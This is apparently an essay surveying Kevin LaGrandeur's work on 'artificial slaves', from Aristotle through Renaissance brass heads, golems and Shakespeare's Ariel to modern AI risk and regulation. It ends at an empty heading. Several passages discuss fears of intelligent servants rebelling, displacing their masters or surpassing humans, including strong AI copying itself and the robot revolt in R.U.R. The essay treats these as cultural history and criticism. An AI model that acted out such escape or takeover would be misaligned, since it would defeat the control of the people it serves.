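# Kevin LaGrandeur on artificial slaves, early-modern androids and the future of work

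## Who Kevin LaGrandeur is and what he means by an artificial slave

Kevin LaGrandeur is a literary scholar who studies how people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them. His main idea is the artificial slave, an intelligent servant that does its maker's work and extends its maker's powers. He argues that people have wanted such servants, and feared losing control of them, for more than two thousand years, and he applies that history to current questions about artificial intelligence and work.

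LaGrandeur holds bachelor's degrees in English and economics from the University of California, Davis, and a 1992 doctorate in English from the University of California, Irvine, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Kevin LaGrandeur*. He taught at Hofstra University until 1999 and then at the New York Institute of Technology (NYIT), where he became professor of English. He is a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank on technology and human well-being. According to The Org's career listing, *Kevin Lagrandeur*, he left NYIT in September 2021 and joined the Global AI Ethics Institute, in Paris, in July 2022. More recent biographies describe him as a former or emeritus professor.

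His best-known work is *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* (2013), which finds artificial servants in Renaissance plays, alchemy and Jewish legend. His other work includes two articles on AI risk and regulation (2011 and 2020), a book chapter on machine emotion (2014) and a collection on technological unemployment, LaGrandeur and Hughes's *Surviving the Machine Age* (2017). The 2013 book received an honorable mention for the 2014 Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Prize, which the University of California, Riverside, runs and awarded to David Wittenberg's *Time Travel*. The publisher's biography for the 2017 collection mistakenly lists LaGrandeur's book as the winner.

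### Aristotle's self-moving tools

LaGrandeur's history starts with a passage on household management in Aristotle's *Politics* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, 1999 edition), a work of the fourth century BCE. The argument goes like this:

1. Every craft needs instruments, and some instruments are alive. A ship's pilot has a lifeless one in the rudder and a living one in the lookout.
2. A household needs instruments for living. Its property is the stock of them, and the slave is a living possession who ranks above all the other tools.
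3. Suppose every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others." The legendary craftsman Daedalus made statues that moved, and in Homer the smith god Hephaestus built tripods that rolled by themselves into the assembly of the gods. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre in the same way, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.
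4. A shuttle produces something beyond its own use, namely cloth. A bed or a garment does not. Life consists of action, not production, so the slave is a servant of action.
5. A possession belongs wholly to its owner, as a part belongs to a whole. The slave is therefore part of the master, "a living but separated part of his bodily frame."

Aristotle also argues that some human beings are fit for this role. He defines a natural slave as a person who can follow reason without possessing it, and who is therefore supposedly better off under a master.

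In *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today* (2013), a short summary of his book, LaGrandeur draws two ideas from Aristotle. The first is that if the slave is a detached part of the master's body, that body extends beyond the skin. LaGrandeur calls it a "distributed somatic network," one body spread over several parts, in which an artificial servant becomes a kind of prosthesis. He also reads Aristotle as more interested in what slaves do than in what they look like. A loom needs no arms or face to stand in for a weaver, because it can weave. This second idea is important to his later argument because it lets him count a group of conjured spirits as an artificial servant.

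The *Politics* gives decent support to both ideas. Aristotle writes that "things are defined by their working and power," and he concedes that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men, so appearance cannot identify a slave. But his own illustration of the principle fits poorly with the idea of a slave as a prosthesis. Once the whole body is destroyed, he says, a hand is a hand in name only, like a hand of stone. A slave has to be a part that keeps working while detached. LaGrandeur's idea of a network at least suggests an answer, which is that command joins the slave to the whole, whereas a hand has to be attached by flesh.

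Elsewhere LaGrandeur summarizes Aristotle more loosely. He says Aristotle remarked that intelligent looms and instruments would make life much better for the Greeks and their slaves, but Aristotle says only that masters would not need slaves. LaGrandeur also calls Aristotle the first to discuss the uses of the artificial slave, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence in *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*, an essay on ancient automata. It quotes a comedy by Crates, an Athenian playwright of the fifth century BCE, in which a character proposes replacing slaves with household goods that move themselves. The table will come when called, the trough will knead the dough and the cup will wash itself. Other comedies of the period had similar scenes. These jokes are better evidence that Greeks *wished* for artificial servants than anything in the *Politics*.

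Arthur Bradley, in *Philosophy and the Machine*, an essay on French theories of ancient slavery and technology, reads Aristotle's sentence about shuttles as a thought experiment. On this reading, Aristotle is defending slavery as necessary because self-moving looms are impossible, so he probably wasn't wishing for them.

*Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* rejects a version of that reading, arguing that Aristotle thought automata were possible, though they did not yet exist. Its evidence includes the golden wheels that Hephaestus fits to his tripods, which he would hardly need if he could enchant their feet. Aristotle also compares the growth of an embryo to an automatic puppet theater that keeps running after one push, and he preserves a comic writer's explanation that Daedalus's statues ran on quicksilver. But his contemporary Palaephatus thought a walking statue impossible and supposed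 that Daedalus had merely been the first to carve one foot in front of the other. The essay also cites the historian Sylvia Berryman, who sees gods at work in the Homeric stories and nothing mechanical.

Even if the essay is right that such machines were plausible, that doesn't mean Aristotle was proposing them. The essay itself concludes that calling technology the only escape from slavery amounted to calling slavery permanent. Greek engineers did build automata from the third century BCE, but as showpieces. In a procession under Ptolemy II, a mechanical statue stood up, poured milk from a golden vessel and sat down again. So LaGrandeur cannot safely cite Aristotle as evidence of an ancient desire for artificial slaves. He can still cite him to show that Aristotle could think of a slave and a sufficiently obedient tool as interchangeable. That narrower claim is most of what LaGrandeur needs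 for his literary readings.

Even that needs a qualification. Strictly, a self-moving loom would replace the weaver's assistant but not the slave, because the loom produces cloth while the slave, by the fourth step above, serves action. A household full of such looms would still need someone to fetch water and lay the table.

The objection rules out the loom as an example, but probably not the whole idea. Aristotle's condition covers every instrument, and a tripod that rolls into a gathering of the gods is more like a waiter than a weaver. Crates's table and cup would qualify too. So an artificial slave in Aristotle's sense has to be an attendant that helps its owner live, and LaGrandeur blurs this when he talks of smart looms. His other idea, of the slave as a prosthesis, holds up rather well against the objection. Bradley reports that the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben also takes the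 slave's work to be the use of the body, which yields no product, and finds in it a zone where the bodies of master and slave are no longer distinct. Bradley calls this reading provocative, but it is close to LaGrandeur's idea of a prosthesis.

A reader of LaGrandeur's summary asked whether premodern writers ever worried that a machine intelligent enough to have free will could no longer ethically serve as an instrument. LaGrandeur answered that he had found little sign of it, because most people accepted Aristotle's view that some intelligent beings were naturally subservient. He added that they mostly used language to draw the line, and that the Greeks thought anyone who did not speak Greek was subhuman. This is a plausible explanation of why the worry is missing, but it goes too far as an account of Aristotle, who defines natural slaves by their capacity for reason rather than their language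 and explicitly calls the slave a human being. Aristotle also reports that some of his contemporaries thought slavery was contrary to nature and therefore unjust, so the objection was available even if few people thought of extending it to statues.

### Self-enhancement and self-displacement

Aristotle did not expect the slave, as a detached part of the master, to cause trouble. He says that part and whole have the same interests, so a master and a natural slave can be friends. Where slavery rests only on law and force, he accepts that their interests conflict and they are not friends. Other Greeks were less confident that slaves would obey. Plato, for example, compared runaway slaves to the statues of Daedalus, which Aristotle used as an example of perfectly obedient tools.

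LaGrandeur's central paradox is that a servant that enlarges its master's powers also takes over some of the master's agency, by which he means the capacity to decide and act. In his words, "the joy of self-enhancement is counterpoised with the anxiety of self-displacement." Both come from the servant's ability to act on a general order and fill in the rest. This ability makes the servant valuable, because a tool that needs instruction at every step saves little effort, but it also means that the master doesn't decide whatever the servant fills in.

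Suppose the owner of a small firm hires an assistant to run her calendar and answer routine mail. At first this frees her to see more clients, and the firm grows. To do the job well, the assistant has to judge which clients are urgent, and after a year he knows this better than she does. Clients learn to ask him. She is more powerful than before because more gets done in her name, but she makes fewer of the decisions and would struggle to take them back if he left.

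LaGrandeur tends to treat two different losses as one. An employer loses control if her assistant starts favoring clients she would have turned away. She can also lose standing if he does exactly what she wants, so well that nobody needs to talk to her. Better supervision helps with the loss of control but not the loss of standing, which a perfectly loyal servant may make worse.

LaGrandeur calls the extended self and the weakened self "fundamentally inseparable." He seems right that delegating means giving up some agency, but the phrase seems to overstate how much. The owner cannot delegate the calendar and also choose every appointment, but she can review it each Friday and keep the important clients for herself. She can partly choose how much agency she gives up, at least while she still understands what the assistant is doing.

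LaGrandeur sees the real danger in the old stories as the possibility that master and slave might change places. Aristotle does not consider this reversal, but his theory makes it easy to describe. He says that whoever can foresee with the mind is a natural master, and whoever carries out the plan with the body is a natural slave. Under this theory, an artificial servant with better foresight than its maker would have the stronger claim to rule.

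### The posthuman, posthumanism and transhumanism

The idea of a self spread over several parts also appears in LaGrandeur's writing on the posthuman. The terms in this field are notoriously confusing, and LaGrandeur's *What is the Difference between Posthumanism and Transhumanism?* (2014) tries to clarify them.

LaGrandeur uses *posthuman* for a condition in which humans and intelligent technology are increasingly intertwined. People who believe in it hold that patterns of information make us what we are. Humanness would then depend on how a being operates, for instance whether it is sentient, intelligent and empathic, rather than on how it looks. *Transhumanism* is the project of using implants, drugs, genetic engineering and other technologies to lengthen human life and to improve minds and senses beyond their normal range. *Posthumanism* is the academic inquiry that follows from the posthuman.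 LaGrandeur reasons that if bodies only carry information, humans do not differ meaningfully from other intelligent systems, whether machines, animals or possibly a colony of bees. The idea of the human being as a unique, self-contained subject then no longer holds, and scholars have to work out what should replace it.

He thinks the posthuman differs from transhumanism mainly by emphasizing two things that transhumanism does not. The first is information and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in systems), and hence digital technology. The second is distributed systems, and on this view a human being consists of other systems and is entangled with still more of them. A transhumanist would see a memory implant as improving a person, while someone who thinks in posthuman terms would ask where the person with the implant ends.

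The 2014 essay does not mention Aristotle, but it resembles his view in two ways, because in both function matters more than form and the self has parts outside the skin. Aristotle, however, uses function to rank beings, and the slave's function is to obey. In the posthuman as LaGrandeur describes it, function is a reason to remove ranks, so anything that thinks and feels as humans do has the same standing.

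David Roden, a philosopher who works on the posthuman, objected that LaGrandeur's markers do not separate posthumanists from humanists. Posthumanists need not believe that humans are merging with technology or that functions and relations are more basic than intrinsic properties, and many committed humanists have held such views. Roden lists Kant and Hegel among the thinkers who put functions, wholes or relations first. He also notes that one can agree with the philosopher Andy Clark that technology helps constitute human subjectivity and still give humans a special moral status. Roden instead distinguishes the two groups by their position on anthropocentrism, the claim that humans have a supreme status that all or most other beings lack. Posthumanists reject this claim, while transhumanists, who want to add new means of cultivating human values to education and politics, largely do not.

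This is a good objection, particularly to one step of the argument. Even if function defines humanness, it doesn't follow that human exceptionalism is dead, because humans might be the only beings that perform the function, or might perform it far better than anything else. LaGrandeur has a partial defense, since some of his essay reports what believers in the posthuman say, and it may be a fair description of the literature he had in mind. But by the end he himself declares that human exceptionalism is dead.

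The legal philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET in 2015, said that the terms often confused him and that he had rarely found attempts to distinguish them illuminating. He named LaGrandeur's attempt as an example but did not criticize it in detail. He preferred Roden's scheme, which splits posthumanism in two. *Critical* posthumanism is a critique of the idea, associated with Descartes, of a unified rational self that stands apart from the world. *Speculative* posthumanism is the claim that our technological successors could be so alien that they would no longer be human. The split is useful because it separates a thesis about what people already are from one about what might come after them. LaGrandeur's single term covers some of each, because he uses it for a "projected state" that also shows what we are.

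LaGrandeur's own usage also shifted. Wennemann's *The Concept of the Posthuman* (2016) opens with a 2015 book review in which LaGrandeur complained that misuse had blurred the boundaries between the terms. He also called the posthuman the state that transhumans aspire to, in which the species is "both morally and physically improved" and perhaps immortal. A year earlier, he had distinguished the posthuman from transhumanism by its focus on information and distributed systems. The two accounts may be compatible if the review was only describing what transhumanists hope for, but a reader who took either as his only definition would misread the other.

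Daryl Wennemann proposes marking which sense of the word is meant. He borrows the method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who gave formal, intuitive and physical space separate symbols so that people would not argue past one another. Wennemann marks biological humanity with a B and personhood, or moral humanity, with an M, and adds further marks for whether a change raises or lowers a being on each scale. A robot could then be a person without being biologically human. An engineered genius with no moral sense would rank higher on the biological scale and lower on the moral one. This exposes a weakness in the phrase "both morally and physically improved," which joins two improvements that might occur separately. However, the notation soon becomes hard to read (one of his labels is "pRhB/M+"), and it has no symbol for how far a self extends into the systems around it, the question that most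 interests LaGrandeur.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. Negro, in *The Surprising Convergence of Transhumanism and Posthumanism* (2025), finds that transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean an enhanced being, while posthumanists use it to mean a new way of understanding ourselves. He compares the two schools to species that evolved separately and came to look alike. LaGrandeur's intertwined human and machine fits neither meaning exactly. It involves real technology, like the transhumanist's posthuman, but it mainly changes the boundary of the self.

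## Brass heads, homunculi, golems and conjured spirits as artificial servants

LaGrandeur's 2013 book has two parts. The first, "Bodies, Body Parts, and Instruments," covers servants shaped like people or parts of people: the homunculus, the golem and the talking brass head. The second, "In Our Operative Image," covers servants that resemble people only in what they do, mainly the spirits that magicians command in Shakespeare's *The Tempest* and Christopher Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus*. Following Aristotle's emphasis on function, LaGrandeur treats each group of spirits as a single system for carrying out a master's orders.

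### Talking heads and the men who made them

LaGrandeur (2020), in *How safe is our reliance on AI, and should we regulate it?*, retells medieval legends about three real scholars who knew a lot about machines. One was Gerbert of Aurillac, who became Pope Sylvester II, brought Arabic numerals to Europe and built a hydraulic clock for Reims Cathedral. In legend he also made a metal head that answered questions, and its bad information led to his death. The English monk William of Malmesbury told the story in 1125, more than a century after Gerbert died, though LaGrandeur calls William a contemporary of Gerbert. In William's version, the head assures Gerbert that he will not die before he says mass in Jerusalem. He then says mass in a church in Rome called Jerusalem and falls fatally ill.

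The theologian Albertus Magnus supposedly built a talking automaton, which a terrified pupil smashed because he thought a demon possessed it. Roger Bacon, the English friar who wrote about flying machines and self-propelled ships, lost his brass head because of a mistake in the astrological calculations for building it.

Robert Greene used the Bacon legend in his comedy *The Honorable History of Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay* (c. 1590). His Bacon wants the brass head to surround England with a wall of brass and to lecture on philosophy. LaGrandeur points out that it would lecture more easily than any professor, so Bacon seems to be building his own replacement. Bacon scoffs when three colleagues warn him that he is overreaching.

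On stage, the head works, but Bacon sleeps through it. Exhausted after seven years of work, he has left his servant Miles to wake him when it speaks. It speaks three times, a few words each time, but Miles thinks the words too trivial to wake Bacon for. A hand with a hammer then appears and breaks the head. LaGrandeur's account, in which the head "implodes upon activation," doesn't match this.

LaGrandeur reads all these tales as warnings about people who try to overcome natural limits, especially inventors. The three medieval scholars valued experiment over ancient authority and borrowed astronomy, astrology and alchemy from the Arabs, whom Christian Europe regarded as enemies. Many people already suspected the learned of magic. Just before accusing Gerbert of it, William of Malmesbury conceded that common people liked to ruin scholars' reputations by saying they talked with the devil. By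 Greene's time, the printing press was also disturbing the social order. An artifact that could think was the most extreme innovation imaginable, and it trespassed on God's work. Two decades earlier, in *The Talking Brass Head as a Symbol of Dangerous Knowledge*, LaGrandeur (1999) had called Greene's brass head an emblem of popular suspicion toward innovative science.

Cornelius Agrippa, a sixteenth-century German physician and writer on magic, gives this reading some firsthand support. In *Three Books of Occult Philosophy*, he complains that preachers had accused him of impiety from the pulpit, and says he hesitated to publish the rest of the work. He adds that people who know nothing of magnets would see one lift iron and attribute this to the devil.

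Greene's play is harder to use as support for this argument. His Bacon renounces magic after two young men, watching their fathers fight in his magic glass, kill each other. But he also defeats a German magician in front of the king and ends the play in royal favor, foretelling a glorious reign, so an audience could have gone home proud of English learning.

### Homunculi, golems and the denial of personhood

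The homunculus and the golem have living bodies, which raises the question of what would entitle anyone to own them. In *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents*, a paper for a Yale conference on nonhuman persons, LaGrandeur (2014) answers that medieval and Renaissance writers generally ranked them below humans by Aristotle's standards of reason and speech.

The earliest recipe LaGrandeur discusses is in the *Book of the Cow*, a magical work from late antiquity or the early Middle Ages. The maker mixes semen with a phosphorescent stone, implants the mixture in a cow or sheep, and feeds blood to the small human that emerges. After a year it can tell him about distant events. The maker can also cut it open alive and smear its fluids on his feet to walk on water. LaGrandeur takes the offhand mention of vivisection as a sign of the creature's status.

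The more famous recipe is in *De natura rerum* ("On the Nature of Things"), a treatise attributed to the physician Paracelsus. The alchemist seals a man's semen in a vessel and leaves it to putrefy in horse dung for forty days, until something transparent begins to move. For another forty weeks, he keeps it at a constant heat and feeds it a preparation of human blood. The result is a living infant with all its limbs, but much smaller than one born of a woman.

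Making a golem was at first a devotional exercise that demonstrated the maker's holiness and wisdom. Golems first appear in late twelfth-century commentaries on the *Sefer Yetzirah* (Book of Creation), a Jewish mystical text, and became mainly servants only in the sixteenth century. The oldest known record of a servant golem is a manuscript from that period about Samuel the Pious, whose golem travelled with him through Germany and France and waited on him but could not speak. This mattered because several Kabbalists held that speech was inseparable from reason. Bahya ben Asher, writing in 1291, explained that the rabbi Rava could give his creature a soul that moved it, but not the rational soul from which speech comes.

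LaGrandeur compares these beliefs with the claims apologists for slavery were making about real people. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, the Scottish theologian John Mair and others argued that American Indians could not reason in any significant way, stood somewhere between beast and human, and could therefore be forced into servitude. Following the historian Anthony Pagden, LaGrandeur adds that Paracelsus grouped the Indians with nymphs, giants and pygmies as "wild men," partly because he thought they bred by a form of spontaneous generation. The comparison with slavery's apologists is the most persuasive part of the argument, because they denied significant reason to people who plainly talked, farmed and waged war, which suggests that they invented the deficiency to justify taking labor they already wanted.

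The golem fits LaGrandeur's account well, because a creature that obeys spoken orders but has no rational soul is very close to Aristotle's natural slave. LaGrandeur says that servant golems were usually mute, but some golems did talk. *Artificial Men*, an essay on alchemy and the homunculus, includes an early thirteenth-century story in which the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira spend three years making a man, who tells them to unmake him before the world falls into idolatry and explains how. This golem is an adviser, not a servant, so the story doesn't contradict LaGrandeur's claim and may even support it.

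The homunculus fits LaGrandeur's account less well. The recipe calls for the alchemist to educate it with great care until it shows intelligence. LaGrandeur quotes this instruction but still concludes that such beings are deficient in reason. According to *Artificial Men*, this homunculus lacks nothing important and even improves on ordinary human bodies. In the treatise that contains the recipe, artificial men grow up to be giants and pygmies "who are the instruments of great matters." This is some evidence that homunculi were meant to serve, but it hardly suggests that they were mindless.

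Treating the recipe as Paracelsus's own opinion is also risky. Karl Sudhoff, who edited his works in the early twentieth century, thought the whole treatise spurious, though perhaps based on authentic fragments. In *Real or Fake?* (2020), Gantenbein found at least three authors and judged that only three chapters were most likely by Paracelsus. According to the summary of the dispute in Theatrum Paracelsicum's *De natura rerum*, he calls the first two books "rather crude forgeries," and the recipe is in the first. The forged parts probably date from the 1560s, some twenty years after Paracelsus died. A forgery can still be evidence of what people in that century believed. But LaGrandeur combines the recipe with remarks from other works, including a book on nymphs in which Paracelsus calls such creatures "beasts" or "things," and the forger may not have shared those views.

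LaGrandeur's other main source is Agrippa, but his inference from Agrippa fails. Agrippa writes that mathematics can produce "works like to naturals," which lack truth and divinity, and he compares them to the automata that Aristotle mentions. LaGrandeur takes "naturals" to mean humanoids without souls, including homunculi. Because Aristotle mentions automata while imagining a more convenient slave, LaGrandeur concludes that Agrippa must think of homunculi as slaves too.

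In context, though, Agrippa is describing what people can make by mathematics *without* natural powers. "Works like to naturals" are artifacts that resemble natural things, such as walking statues or a wooden dove that flies. A homunculus grows from natural matter, so it would belong with the natural things, as Agrippa's own manlike creature does. In his first book, which the website Esoteric Archives reproduces, he says he has seen a form like a man hatch from an egg under a hen, and knows how to make one. Magicians call it the true mandrake. He mentions it in a chapter on how prepared matter receives life from the stars, along with a "sensible soul," one capable of sensation, which the walking statues lack.

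Citing Aristotle on automata doesn't show that they are slaves either, because a writer can borrow his example without his argument. But LaGrandeur overlooks better evidence just after the passage he quotes, where Agrippa mentions golden statues that served guests as cupbearers and carvers. These statues are artificial servants, but they are machines, not homunculi.

LaGrandeur also describes two medieval theologians who objected to making homunculi. William of Auvergne, a thirteenth-century bishop of Paris, thought it wrong to create any artificial animal just to kill it. He also worried that collecting semen for the purpose was too much like what demons did to breed monsters. Alonso Tostado, in the fifteenth century, believed that a homunculus would need a rational soul, which had to come from God, so its maker would be trying to coerce God into supplying one. Tostado therefore grants the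 homunculus the rational soul that LaGrandeur's general account says it lacked. As LaGrandeur presents them, neither man argues that a homunculus should be free.

### Ariel and Mephistopheles

Prospero, the exiled duke of Milan in *The Tempest*, rules an island by magic. LaGrandeur sees the island as a kind of machine, in which Prospero binds spirits, living creatures and the environment into one intelligent network. Ariel, his chief spirit, is the "user interface" through which Prospero communicates with the rest. LaGrandeur compares Ariel to the voice of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

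The Tempest supports this reading. When Prospero wants a shipwreck that hurts nobody, he gives the order to Ariel, who raises the storm, scatters the passengers around the island and hides the ship safely in a harbor. Prospero then checks that Ariel has carried out every point. Later he gives Ariel power over a "rabble" of lesser spirits and leaves him to bring them to put on a show.

Ariel, however, does not fit the argument about personhood. He is eloquent, and he reasons well enough to tell Prospero that he would pity his prisoners if he saw them. Ariel serves because Prospero once freed him from a tree and threatens to put him back in one. In Aristotle's terms, this is slavery by force rather than by nature, and Ariel asks for his liberty in his first scene.

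In *Doctor Faustus*, a scholar conjures the devil Mephistopheles, whom LaGrandeur describes as the interface to a hidden network of demons. LaGrandeur titles his chapter on the play "losing control of the servant network," but Faustus has little control from the start, because the demons serve Lucifer. Mephistopheles tells Faustus at their first meeting that he came of his own accord and cannot serve him without Lucifer's permission. Faustus then trades his soul for twenty-four years of service. Mephistopheles performs many of the marvels he asks for, but refuses to say who made the world and threatens to tear him to pieces when Faustus thinks of repenting.

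Calling these spirits artificial is also a stretch, since neither magician made them. Aristotle's principle about function explains why a servant need not look human, but it doesn't make an already existing servant an artifact. LaGrandeur could reply that Prospero creates the arrangement, even though he doesn't create the spirits in it. That defense is reasonable for *The Tempest*, but not for *Doctor Faustus*, where Lucifer's hierarchy exists before Faustus begins conjuring.

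### How the servants fail

In *Do Medieval and Renaissance Androids Presage the Posthuman?*, LaGrandeur (2010) claims that all the creators in the fiction he examines risk losing control of their creations, which calls the creators' own agency into question. But the stories go wrong in quite different ways, as two further cases show. In one golem tale from *Artificial Men*, a rabbi erases a letter from the forehead of his ever-growing creature, which collapses and crushes him. In *The Tempest*, Caliban, an islander enslaved by Prospero, plots with two drunken castaways to murder his master.

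| Story | What goes wrong | Does the master lose control? |
|---|---|---|
| Gerbert's head | Misleading answer | No, he misunderstands a true answer |
| Bacon's head in legend | Error in construction | No, he builds it wrongly |
| Albertus's automaton | Frightened bystander | No, a pupil destroys it |
| Bacon's head in Greene | Neglect | No, he sleeps and his servant fails to wake him |
| The growing golem | Growth, then a fatal collapse | Partly, though he can still stop it |
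| Caliban | Revolt | No, the plot fails |
| Faustus's demons | Bad bargain | He never really had it |

By this count, only the golem gets even partly out of control, and none of the brass heads disobeys anyone. Caliban rebels deliberately, but he is flesh and blood and counts as an artificial servant only if the whole island is Prospero's machine.

LaGrandeur's wider idea of self-displacement covers more of the cases, because a maker can lose standing or judgment even when the servant behaves perfectly. If Greene's Bacon had stayed awake, his brass head would have rivaled him as a lecturer. Gerbert relied on his own brass head in a matter of life and death. But the wider idea competes with LaGrandeur's other explanation, that the tales express distrust of scholars. A storyteller who wants to punish a proud man can use almost any disaster, so the choice of disaster reveals little about the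 risks of delegating.

Prospero is the hardest case for the paradox. He keeps control of Ariel throughout, frees him as promised, and gives up magic of his own accord. Ariel enlarges Prospero's powers without taking his place. The play's nearly perfect example of displacement happened years earlier in Milan, when Prospero handed the government to his brother Antonio so that he could study, and Antonio took the dukedom. With Ariel, Prospero gives exact orders, demands reports and sets an end date for his service. Even so, he slips once, forgetting Caliban's plot while he enjoys the spirits' show.

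The epilogue partly supports LaGrandeur. Prospero says that the strength he has left is his own, and that it is faint. His powers lay in the network, as the idea of the servant as a prosthesis would predict. But he chose to give them up, and the play's events suggest that a careful master can use servants to extend his powers without losing control to them.

### Reviews and the problem of anachronism

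The book's reviewers liked its range. In *Renaissance Quarterly*, the historian Elly Truitt (2014) called it "ambitious" and a complement to recent scholarship on automata, according to IEET's publicity notice, *Kevin LaGrandeur published new book Artificial Slaves* (2017). The notice also includes praise from Ernest Rufleth, writing in *Configurations*, for the way LaGrandeur applies systems theory to the servants of Prospero and Faustus. The reviewer for *Science Fiction Studies* found that the book made familiar texts strange, and thought few readers would finish it still believing that artificial slaves are unique to the modern age.

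Despite that praise, LaGrandeur's comparison is open to the obvious objection that it is anachronistic. He calls Greene's head a "proto-AI" and says that the old servants "eerily prefigure" robots and intelligent networks. According to a review of *The Automaton in English Renaissance Literature*, a collection on the same period, early modern automata were not a crucial step in a story of technological progress, and they rarely embodied a mechanical view of the world and more commonly suggested magic. The online SF Encyclopedia adds that for at least a thousand years, people don't seem to have feared that automata would change history.

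LaGrandeur has a fair answer to the first point, because he insists that magic and science overlapped in this period and treats the overlap as part of his subject. There is also other evidence of interest in such devices. Gulizia (2016), reviewing Truitt's own book on medieval technological marvels, notes that people in the Middle Ages constantly debated their value, origin and use. The second point is a stronger objection. The pupil who smashed Albertus's automaton was afraid of a demon, and William of Malmesbury accused Gerbert of sorcery. These fears about souls and reputations resemble a fear of being ruled or replaced by machines only in a fairly general way.

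"Interface" is a good comparison for Ariel, and it draws attention to how much Prospero does through one spirit. In the 2010 article, LaGrandeur is suitably cautious, saying that the old androids anticipate questions about the posthuman self "in a broad sense." But in his summary of the book, he goes further and says that modern cyberneticists "directly descend" from the experimental thinkers behind these tales. A resemblance between Ariel and HAL cannot establish descent, because similar stories could arise independently wherever people keep servants and worry about them. A historian would have to trace how ideas or methods passed from Renaissance magicians to twentieth-century engineers.

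## LaGrandeur on AI risk, machine emotion and regulation

LaGrandeur applies his history of artificial servants to real machines in *The Persistent Peril of the Artificial Slave* (2012), first published in *Science Fiction Studies* in 2011. Following the historian Timothy Lenoir, he describes cybernetics as a search for "mastery and control." Its founders, including Norbert Wiener and Warren McCulloch, wanted security in an unpredictable postwar world.

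LaGrandeur thinks such mastery is "tenuous," and his main example is *strong AI*, meaning systems designed to learn and evolve on their own. Experts who expect strong AI reason that these systems would improve exponentially, learn to copy themselves and eventually surpass human beings. LaGrandeur says the prospect provokes both paranoia and joy in Silicon Valley, depending on how far each expert thinks people could control the result.

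He also predicts that a truly intelligent artificial servant is "most likely to arise from the search for automated ..." He takes his reasons from P. W. Singer, who writes about military technology. Singer argued that the military supplied most of the money for AI research, that the wars in the Middle East gave it a strong motive to invest, and that its network of contractors could combine the results.

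This forecast was wrong about where the technology would come from. The strongest models of 2026 come from commercial companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell them for general use. Armed forces then adopted them. In 2024, for example, Anthropic and the data company Palantir announced a partnership to supply Claude models to American defense and intelligence agencies. LaGrandeur was therefore right to connect intelligent servants with war. But Singer's argument depended on who was paying for the research, and private investors now pay for the leading models.

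### Is the fear archetypal?

In his abstract for the 2011 essay, in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts*, LaGrandeur calls the rebellious artificial slave "an archetype that spans Western history." In his 2020 article on regulation, he says that fears about intelligent tools are so embedded in "our collective psyche" that they are archetypal. He supports this with warnings from Greek myth through to Elon Musk.

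One of the earliest examples is Talos, a metal giant that Hephaestus built to protect Crete. Talos held ships against his red-hot body until they burned, then threw them into the sea with their crews. LaGrandeur offers him as a warning about intelligent tools, but Talos was a guard whose job was to burn strange ships, and he endangered sailors rather than his masters.

Wiener is LaGrandeur's most important modern source. According to LaGrandeur, Wiener's main worries about the machines he had helped make possible were that they would take people's jobs and that people would let them make important decisions without asking about the principles behind them. He expected the first problem to resolve itself eventually, but not the second. He illustrated the second with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes on a magic paw for a hundred pounds. A company agent then brings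 him exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death at the factory.

The story illustrates delegation well, but nobody in it rebels. The paw grants the wish exactly, and the father suffers because he asked for the money without ruling out terrible ways of getting it. His mistake resembles that of Gerbert, who misunderstood a true answer from his brass head.

The other people LaGrandeur cites have different fears. The philosopher Martin Heidegger worried that technology was teaching people to see the world as a stock of materials to measure and use, a concern that has little to do with servants. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, feared in 2000 that he was helping to build tools that might replace the human species. Musk has predicted that people will become an inferior species and that a "terminator scenario" might destroy them. LaGrandeur links these fears to human weakness, since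 people fail to anticipate what their inventions will do and cannot resist offloading their work. That is plausible, but it would apply to almost any powerful invention. By 2020, his 2011 archetype of a rebellious slave had become a general nervousness about human ingenuity.

Even if the fear is as old as LaGrandeur believes, its age is poor evidence of danger. The Greeks who told stories about Talos had never seen an intelligent machine, so they cannot have been reacting to how such machines behave. They did own slaves, who could run away or revolt, and their experience with them may well have shaped the stories. That experience is informative about the risks of relying on somebody else's judgment, but somebody has to test a particular program to find out how likely it is to deceive its users.

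An old fear can also lead some people to watch for a robot uprising and overlook a hiring program that discriminates, and lead others to dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. LaGrandeur quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who complained that Musk was distorting public debate with "far-fetched" takeover scenarios. LaGrandeur seems to sympathize with researchers who prefer to focus on present harms, and he adds that most of the historical worries were also about how people use their inventions. That fits Wiener well, but not the pupil who smashed Albertus's automaton.

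In *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, the historian Tobias Higbie (2012) instead attributes robot revolt to modern labor conflict. He studies the reception of *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot." In the play, a corporation sells artificial workers with no personal wishes, until a company scientist gives a few hundred of them some human qualities. The robots organize and kill almost everyone, sparing only a builder because he works with his hands. Shortly before the end, the general manager plans to open factories in every country and make "National Robots" who will hate one another, so that they can never unite again.

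Higbie finds that audiences in the early 1920s, who had just lived through a wave of strikes and the Russian Revolution, disagreed about the Robots along class lines. John Corbin of the *New York Times* linked the play to a bestseller about the revolt of "inferior" people against civilization. Rosa Knuuti, writing for the radical union Industrial Workers of the World, saw the slaughtered humans as the ruling class. Trade unionists often enjoyed the revolt. By the 1930s, artists were drawing robots as metal machines, and mass unemployment had made them a symbol of automation. Their association with rebellious workers had faded.

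Higbie's evidence is a problem for the idea that everyone shares this fear. Part of the audience hoped for what the rest feared, and the popular meaning of the robot changed within about fifteen years. LaGrandeur could reply that his artificial slave is a worker by definition and that masters have always had reason to fear their workers. That would reconcile the two accounts fairly well, but the archetype would then express a fear that masters have and other people need not share.

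### Would feelings make a robot safe?

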